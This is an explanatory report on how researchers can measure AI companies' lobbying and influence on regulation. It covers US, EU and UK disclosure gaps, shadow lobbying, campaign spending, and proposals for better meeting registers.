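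A convincing test needs a record of what each group asked for before officials started drafting. Responses to early government requests for information, such as the Action Plan submissions, would provide part of this record, and freedom of information requests could add emails and position papers. The researcher would code everything the groups asked for, including what they didn't get, and compare it with the agency's first internal outline and every later draft.

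For each change, the researcher would then list every other possible cause, such as the wording of the law, a foreign rule, a court case, another commenter or an official's own view. Dür calls this process-tracing, in which a researcher follows a decision step by step and checks rival explanations. It can cover only a few decisions at a time and relies heavily on interviews, in which lobbyists may exaggerate their influence and officials may deny that they gave way. Documents from the time are more reliable, though a missing document doesn't prove that nothing happened.

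The change to the discrimination risk would be a good case to try this on. The second and third drafts are public, and Corporate Europe Observatory has seen the lobbying papers, but the researcher would still need what the working group's chairs wrote to each other between the two drafts. The companies probably caused the change if the idea of making the risk optional first appears in the chairs' notes after a developers' workshop, alongside the companies' reasons, but probably not if the chairs planned it before any developer asked. The researcher should also check whether the chairs refused other requests from the same papers, and whether any academics or member states had independently asked for the same change.

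## What the records leave out

Officials also talk to companies by phone, at dinners and through political advisers, and most of this contact never appears in public records. These gaps can make companies look more or less influential than they are, depending on whose contacts are missing.

### How missing contacts distort an estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meeting with a minister makes a rule 2 points less strict on a scale from 0 to 10. A researcher compares rules whose target companies have a meeting on the register with rules whose target companies have none. If 30% of the second group reached the minister by phone, and calls work as well as meetings, their rules are also softer, by 0.6 points on average. The researcher then finds a gap of only 1.4 points. In general,

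measured effect = true effect × (1 − h)

where h is the share of companies with no recorded meeting that had contact anyway. If nearly every large AI developer has such contact, h is close to 1, and the register will show almost no effect however much the contact matters.

Missing records inflate the estimated return on lobbying when the companies that report lobbying also seek influence in ways the records miss. Suppose a company reports $1 million of lobbying, spends another $9 million on elections, and gains $20 million from the resulting policy. Counting only the reported lobbying gives a return of $20 per dollar, but the return on everything the company spent is $2 per dollar.

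### Who has to register in Washington

An American company with its own lobbyists must register if its lobbying costs more than $16,000 a quarter, and a lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both figures have applied since January 2025, according to guidance from the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate.

These thresholds hide almost none of the large AI developers' lobbying, since Anthropic's lobbying in early 2026 cost nearly 100 times the in-house limit. They hide more of the lobbying by campaign groups. A hundred groups that each spent $15,000 a quarter would spend $6 million a year in total without filing anything, so counts like Public Citizen's probably overstate the business share a little.

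The money thresholds apply only if somebody at the company or firm counts as a lobbyist. To count, a person must make more than one lobbying contact and, over any three months, spend at least 20% of their working time for the client on lobbying. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter, so she could spend 100 hours on lobbying without counting as a lobbyist. That is enough for 50 one-hour meetings with an hour's preparation for each.

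The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, no matter how much the client pays.

Once a company has registered, the 20% rule affects which people the company must name more than how much spending it must report. It must count all its lobbying costs, including the time of employees who are not lobbyists and payments to outside firms that do not have to register. If OpenAI's chief executive flew to Washington to lobby on a bill, the company's total should include his plane ticket and part of his salary, but the form would not have to name him.

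Whether a conversation counts as lobbying also depends on the official. Everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, including the White House staff, is a covered official, but most career civil servants are not, even at senior levels. So a company that discusses model testing with a career scientist at the Commerce Department has not made a lobbying contact. This may be the most serious gap for safety rules, because the staff who first draft a rule can influence it more than the people who approve it, as they did in the Federal Reserve's debit card case.

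Technical communications that a government contract requires also do not count as lobbying contacts, but attempts to influence policy or win a new contract do. AI developers sell to many agencies, and a briefing on what a model can do may easily turn into an argument about how to regulate it.

Even when the law covers a contact, it requires the filer to name only the chamber of Congress or the agency. Suppose a lobbyist meets ten House members and changes the minds of two. The effect is 20 percentage points among the members the lobbyist met, but a researcher who knows only that the lobbyist contacted "the House" has to measure it across all 435 members, where it is about half a point.

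Each lobbying total combines every issue a company lobbied on, and the totals are not always comparable between companies. The law lets some organisations use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes lobbying state governments and urging the public to contact officials. The ordinary method leaves both out. A company that spent $1 million on federal lobbying and $3 million on state lobbying and advertisements could report either $1 million or $4 million, depending on the method. The form has a box showing which method the filer used, so researchers should check it before ranking companies by spending.

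### How much lobbying goes unregistered

Shadow lobbying is paid work to influence policy that goes unreported because it falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. *Shadow Lobbyists and the Revolving Door*, a 2013 post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, quotes a law professor who thinks people can do "a hell of a lot of lobbying" in 19% of their time.

The best-known estimate of the amount of unreported lobbying comes from two political scientists, Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas. They drew a random sample from a commercial directory of lobbyists, and students searched online for each person's current and past jobs (LaPira 2013, *How much lobbying is there in Washington?*). Of the people who worked to influence policy, 52.3% reported no lobbying in 2012, with a margin of error of 5.1 points.

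To estimate spending from the number of people, LaPira assumed that an unregistered person does as much lobbying as a registered one, worth about $270,000 a year. That gives a total of $6.7 billion for 2012, compared with the $3.3 billion that the organisations LaPira studied had disclosed. If unregistered people did half as much, the total would be about $5 billion, and if they did a fifth as much, it would be about $4 billion. The estimate could also be too low, because the directory probably omits many people who influence policy as a small part of another job.

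The 2023 version of *Shadow Lobbyists*, by the economists Rocco d'Este, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, values the work of unregistered former members of Congress and senior staff at $149 million, less than a twentieth of LaPira's estimate of undisclosed spending. The two figures measure different things, since the economists counted only former members and staff at lobbying firms. They consider their figure a lower bound because it leaves out companies' own offices, think tanks and strategy consultancies.

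Their results also cast doubt on whether people obey the 20% rule. A lobbying firm's revenue rose by 10% to 20% when one of these unregistered people joined, about as much as a typical registered lobbyist brings in. Someone who kept to the rule would have to do this in a fifth of the time. Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, joined a law firm as a policy adviser, and its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. He did not register as a lobbyist until 2016. The case doesn't prove he broke the rule, because clients may have come for his name and had other people do the lobbying. Nobody routinely checks whether people obey the rule, because lobbyists calculate their own hours and Congress's auditors examine only the reports that people file.

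The gap in the records is wider for lobbying on regulations than on bills. LaPira found that former congressional staff were more likely to register than people who had worked for federal agencies. He infers that people regarded their work on Dodd-Frank as lobbying while Congress was considering the bill, but not once agencies were writing its rules. If Congress required audits of AI developers, lobbying on the law could therefore seem to fall just as an agency started to decide what the audits must cover.

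Shadow lobbying makes AI lobbying look smaller than it is, but it may have little effect on the measured growth rate. If half of AI lobbyists were unregistered in both 2022 and 2025, the number of registered ones would grow as fast as the total. Growth would be overstated only if a larger share of them were registered in 2025 than in 2022.

### The White House since January 2025

A White House official confirmed in February 2025 that the second Trump administration would not release its visitor logs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025). The Presidential Records Act shields these logs until five years after a president leaves office. If Trump serves until January 2029, researchers will have to wait until 2034 to learn from them who visited his staff about the AI bills of 2026.

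The White House science and budget offices should be an exception, because they are agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that people can request these offices' visitor logs, according to Public Citizen's account of a lawsuit it brought in 2017. In the settlement, signed on 13 February 2018, the Secret Service agreed to send its logs to the White House every month. The White House would sort them within a week and pass them to four agencies, which would have a month to post them online. Public Citizen lists the four as the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Council on Environmental Quality and the drug control office.

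OMB and OSTP matter most for AI. OMB reviews draft regulations, and OSTP advises the president on technology. OSTP's *Science* page includes a memorandum on the copying of American AI models.

The monthly posting has lapsed at OMB. On 1 September 2026, OMB's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* page listed visitor records from January 2017 to December 2020 and nothing later. OSTP also posted logs up to December 2020. Neither agency mentioned visitor logs in its latest answer to the Justice Department's question about what records it publishes without waiting for a request.

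Researchers can still request the logs, because the 2013 ruling does not depend on the settlement, but they may wait a long time. In a single year, OMB lost three permanent staff and five contractors who handled requests, according to its *2025 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report* (2026). OSTP's *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026) lists two full-time staff and a lawyer who helps them, for 239 requests in the 2025 fiscal year. Across 25 departments and agencies, full-time staff for such requests fell by 16% in a year and backlogs grew by 27%, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the federal office that mediates disputes over requests.

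One recent case suggests that a request can take more than a year. In March 2025 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked for the calendars of OMB's director, Russell Vought, and two other officials. It sued on 13 April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Office of Management and Budget*, having received nothing. In its report, OMB describes the director's calendar as a record it publishes without being asked, but the latest of Vought's calendars on its page is from 2021, in Trump's first term.

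A successful request may still produce an incomplete log. In the first batch it released under the settlement, OMB redacted 534 of about 2,000 entries, 474 of them for personal privacy, according to the Associated Press' *Who is visiting the White House?* (2018). OSTP redacted 75 of about 650. Public Citizen doubted that the privacy concerns were legitimate. The logs also left out the purpose of each meeting.

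Without the logs, researchers have to rely on visits the press covers, mostly by famous chief executives at events the White House wants people to notice. An average based on these visits would probably overstate what an ordinary visit is worth.

The logs always left out phone calls, video meetings and conversations elsewhere in Washington, because the Secret Service needs to know only who is coming through the gate. They probably understate the access of the best-connected people, since a chief executive who has the president's mobile number needs fewer appointments than a trade association that has to go through his staff.

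### Advisers in London, unregistered lobbyists in Brussels

British departments publish special advisers' meetings only if they were with senior media figures. In 2026 a freedom of information request revealed 16 meetings between technology companies and Varun Chandra, Keir Starmer's business adviser, none of which appeared in a quarterly return. The technology department's return for late 2025 also has 16 rows in which one of six large AI developers met a minister alone. Chandra's meetings weren't only with those six, but the comparison shows how much one adviser's meetings could add to the published record.

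Most of these missing meetings probably involve large companies, since smaller firms complain that they can't reach the prime minister's office. If so, the published returns understate how much more access the largest companies have. The effect on the business share of all meetings is harder to guess, because advisers' meetings with unions and campaign groups are missing too.

A researcher who matches MEPs' meetings to the Transparency Register by computer will miss meetings with unregistered lobbyists and meetings logged under a name that differs from the one in the register. Large companies with offices in Brussels are nearly always registered, so the missed meetings are probably mostly with smaller organisations, which makes the large companies' share of meetings look too high.

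MEPs also differ in how carefully they publish their meetings, even under the wider rules of recent years, and this can distort the share of meetings recorded as being with companies. Suppose one group of MEPs holds 60 meetings with companies and 40 with campaign groups, and publishes 90% of each. Another group holds 90 with companies and 10 with campaign groups, but publishes only half of each. The published records show 99 company meetings out of 140, or 71%, while the true share is 75%. If the MEPs who published less had mostly met campaign groups, the published share would be too high.

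The largest gap in the European records may be lobbying of national governments. The Commission's register and the Parliament's records do not cover meetings with national ministers. These governments vote on EU laws through the Council, and Google and Microsoft sent their lobbying papers on the AI Code of Practice to member states.

### Money for elections

AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants stricter rules on campaign money. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. At their third-quarter 2026 pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together would take six years to spend that much on lobbying.

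Lobbying forms do not cover any of this money. Some of it went to super PACs, which must disclose their donors and may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The rest went to "dark money" groups, which do not have to name their donors, so the true total may be higher.

Campaign Legal Center argues that the donors are trying to elect candidates who will adopt their preferred policies. But those preferences differ. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, while Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman have backed a super PAC that wants lighter regulation. Their total donations measure how much the industry cares about the election, but not how hard it is pushing for any one policy.

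The older finding that campaign contributions buy few votes may not apply here. It concerned contributions of at most $10,000 per candidate, while a super PAC can spend millions in one district. The prospect of such spending can influence officials even if no money is spent. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled that in 2023 Andreessen and Horowitz's firm announced it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose others. Many elected officials reportedly took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If some of them dropped a bill as a result, donation records would not show it.

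### When hidden meetings change a ranking

Newspapers often use registers to rank companies by access, and hidden meetings can make the ranking wrong. In this invented example, three companies have the same published meetings in both cases, but company B's hidden meetings differ:

| Company | Published | Hidden, case 1 | Total, case 1 | Hidden, case 2 | Total, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
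| B | 8 | 10 | 18 | 6 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

In case 1, the register ranks A first, but B had the most access. In case 2, B had twice as many hidden meetings as A, but the register's ranking is still correct.

B overtakes A only if its hidden meetings outnumber A's by more than four, the gap on the register. B has two-thirds as many published meetings as A, so it overtakes A if the register captures less than two-thirds as large a share of B's meetings as of A's. The register captures 80% of A's meetings, so the threshold for B is 53%. B overtakes A in case 1, where the register captures 44% of B's meetings, but not in case 2, where it captures 57%.

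A researcher can test a ranking without seeing the undisclosed meetings by asking how uneven disclosure would have to be to reverse it. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 84 published meetings on AI with business and 12 with civil society groups. Civil society could have had more meetings in total only if the register captured its meetings at less than one-seventh the rate it captured business meetings, which is hard to believe. But a gap of two or three meetings between OpenAI and Microsoft could easily disappear if an adviser's diary were published.

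### What interviews and news reports add

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn about unrecorded influence. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The experts were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

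| Channel | Interviews that named it | Where it might leave a record |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Speeches, reports and voluntary standards |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 of 17 | Lobbying filings and registers, in part |
| Academic capture, or influence through researchers | 10 of 17 | Funding statements in papers |
| Information management | 9 of 17 | Rarely anywhere |

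Agenda-setting here means steering policy discussions towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Experts described companies that warn of losing a race with China, or that publish their own safety policies so that governments will use them as the starting point for rules. Information management includes withholding facts about a model and showing officials only its most appealing uses. One expert cited OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

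The interviews are good evidence that well-placed observers see these channels in use, most of which would not appear in any official record. They are much weaker evidence of how often companies succeed. The researchers found some of the experts through referrals and invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews lack the companies' accounts of the same conversations. The table may also have prompted the experts to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. Most of the experts did not believe industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, which is easy to miss when people quote only the figure of 15 out of 17.

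*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports instead. It lists 27 "mechanisms of capture", including lobbying, bribery, hyping a technology and complaining about unfair rules. Two of the researchers read each of 100 articles and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms.

The team chose 25 of the articles at random from 100 that its own experts had collected on AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits, which the team selected from more than 24,000 search results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the expert-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

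The two readers initially agreed on every mechanism in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. They settled their differences by discussion, which makes the dataset cleaner but doesn't show that another pair would reach the same result. Some categories, such as "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action), also require a judgement about motive.

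News coverage can show that a tactic exists and give researchers cases to investigate. It can't show how common the tactic is, because reporters hear about some kinds of events far more often than others. Suppose there are 1,000 private dinners between AI executives and officials, of which journalists report one in 500, and 20 court cases, of which they report half. Newspapers would then report two dinners and ten court cases. This may be part of why companies disregarding or misinterpreting laws appeared so often in the articles, and why lobbying appeared so rarely in the Reuters ones.

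Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any rules, but they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but the count of 249 doesn't establish it, since capture requires that a company sought a worse rule and got it. Their list is more useful as a guide to where else to look when a register shows little contact.

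### Registers that close some of the gaps

Three existing records each fill a gap that the American filings leave open:

| Record | What it adds | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's monthly communication reports | Names of the senior officials contacted, including by phone | Emails, chance meetings, and policy talks that the official started |
| The Federal Reserve's meeting summaries | Meetings with the staff who draft rules, often with the company's documents | Contacts with other agencies and Congress |
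| The European Commission's published minutes | What people discussed, for more than 1,400 officials | More junior staff and national governments |

Canadian lobbyists must file a report by the middle of each month on their arranged conversations with senior officials in the month before. Each report gives the date, the official's name and post, and the subject. If American lobbyists filed such reports, a researcher could compare the votes of House members a lobbyist met with the votes of members the lobbyist did not meet. But Canada's system depends on people registering as lobbyists, so it would miss shadow lobbying.

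The Federal Reserve's summaries are the best model for disclosing meetings on AI rules because they cover the people who draft the rules. A summary with the company's slides attached can show what the company asked for before a draft existed. The Commission's minutes cover many more subjects, but officials write them, and a short note may leave out the most important point.

If lobbyists reported their meetings, as in Canada, and officials reported theirs, as at the Commission, researchers could estimate how many meetings neither side reports. Suppose lobbyists report 60 meetings with an AI regulator, officials report 50, and 40 appear on both lists. Officials have then reported two-thirds of the meetings on the lobbyists' list. If they also reported two-thirds of all meetings, the total is 75. The two lists together contain 70 different meetings, so five are on neither. This method, which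 biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two sides' omissions are unrelated. But companies and officials often want to hide the same meetings, so 75 is probably too low.

Better registers would not reveal agenda-setting or threats to fund a politician's opponent. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would do enough to limit industry's influence. The researchers suggest that governments and civil society could start by building their own technical expertise.

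### Privacy, security and candour

Privacy matters most for people who take a risk by talking to officials. A researcher at an AI company who thinks its safety tests are inadequate may want to warn a regulator, and a register that published the meeting would reveal it to her employer. Registers could protect such people by listing organisations but not individuals who come on their own behalf. This exemption would be much narrower than withholding any name on privacy grounds, as OMB did with nearly a quarter of its first visitor entries.

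The security argument for secrecy is strongest for what people discussed. If a developer finds that its model can help someone attack a power grid, it should tell the government at once, and nobody should publish the minutes before the company has fixed the problem. The Freedom of Information Act already allows agencies to withhold national security and confidential business information. Security and confidentiality rarely justify hiding that a company met an official, especially months later. The Biden administration published its visitor logs but left out a few sensitive meetings.

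Supporters of confidentiality argue that officials need frank advice and will not get it if every remark becomes public. This argument has some support in American law, which lets agencies withhold internal discussions that precede a decision. Companies may also be less willing to admit weaknesses in their models if competitors can read the minutes. The Federal Reserve recorded hundreds of meetings while it wrote the Dodd-Frank rules, which suggests that disclosure doesn't keep companies away, but those records can't show what the banks would have said in private.

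Stricter rules can also lead people to stop registering as lobbyists, which leaves their contacts with officials out of the records. A 2007 law made former members of Congress and their senior staff wait a year or two before lobbying, and d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen think this gave people more reason to avoid registering. LaPira blames the stigma attached to the word "lobbyist" and President Obama's limits on hiring lobbyists. None of these researchers measured how many people stopped registering for these reasons, but the incentive is clear. A rule that covered every outsider who discussed a draft with an official would give people less reason to avoid the label.

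Delaying publication of the minutes would address many of the objections. An agency writing AI safety rules could log each contact the day it happened, publish the names and dates every month, and hold back the minutes until the rule was final. Researchers would lose little, since they usually study finished rules, but campaign groups need to know what companies are asking for while they can still respond. For them, the agency could publish a short summary of each request before it settled the draft, leaving out technical details the company had shared in confidence.
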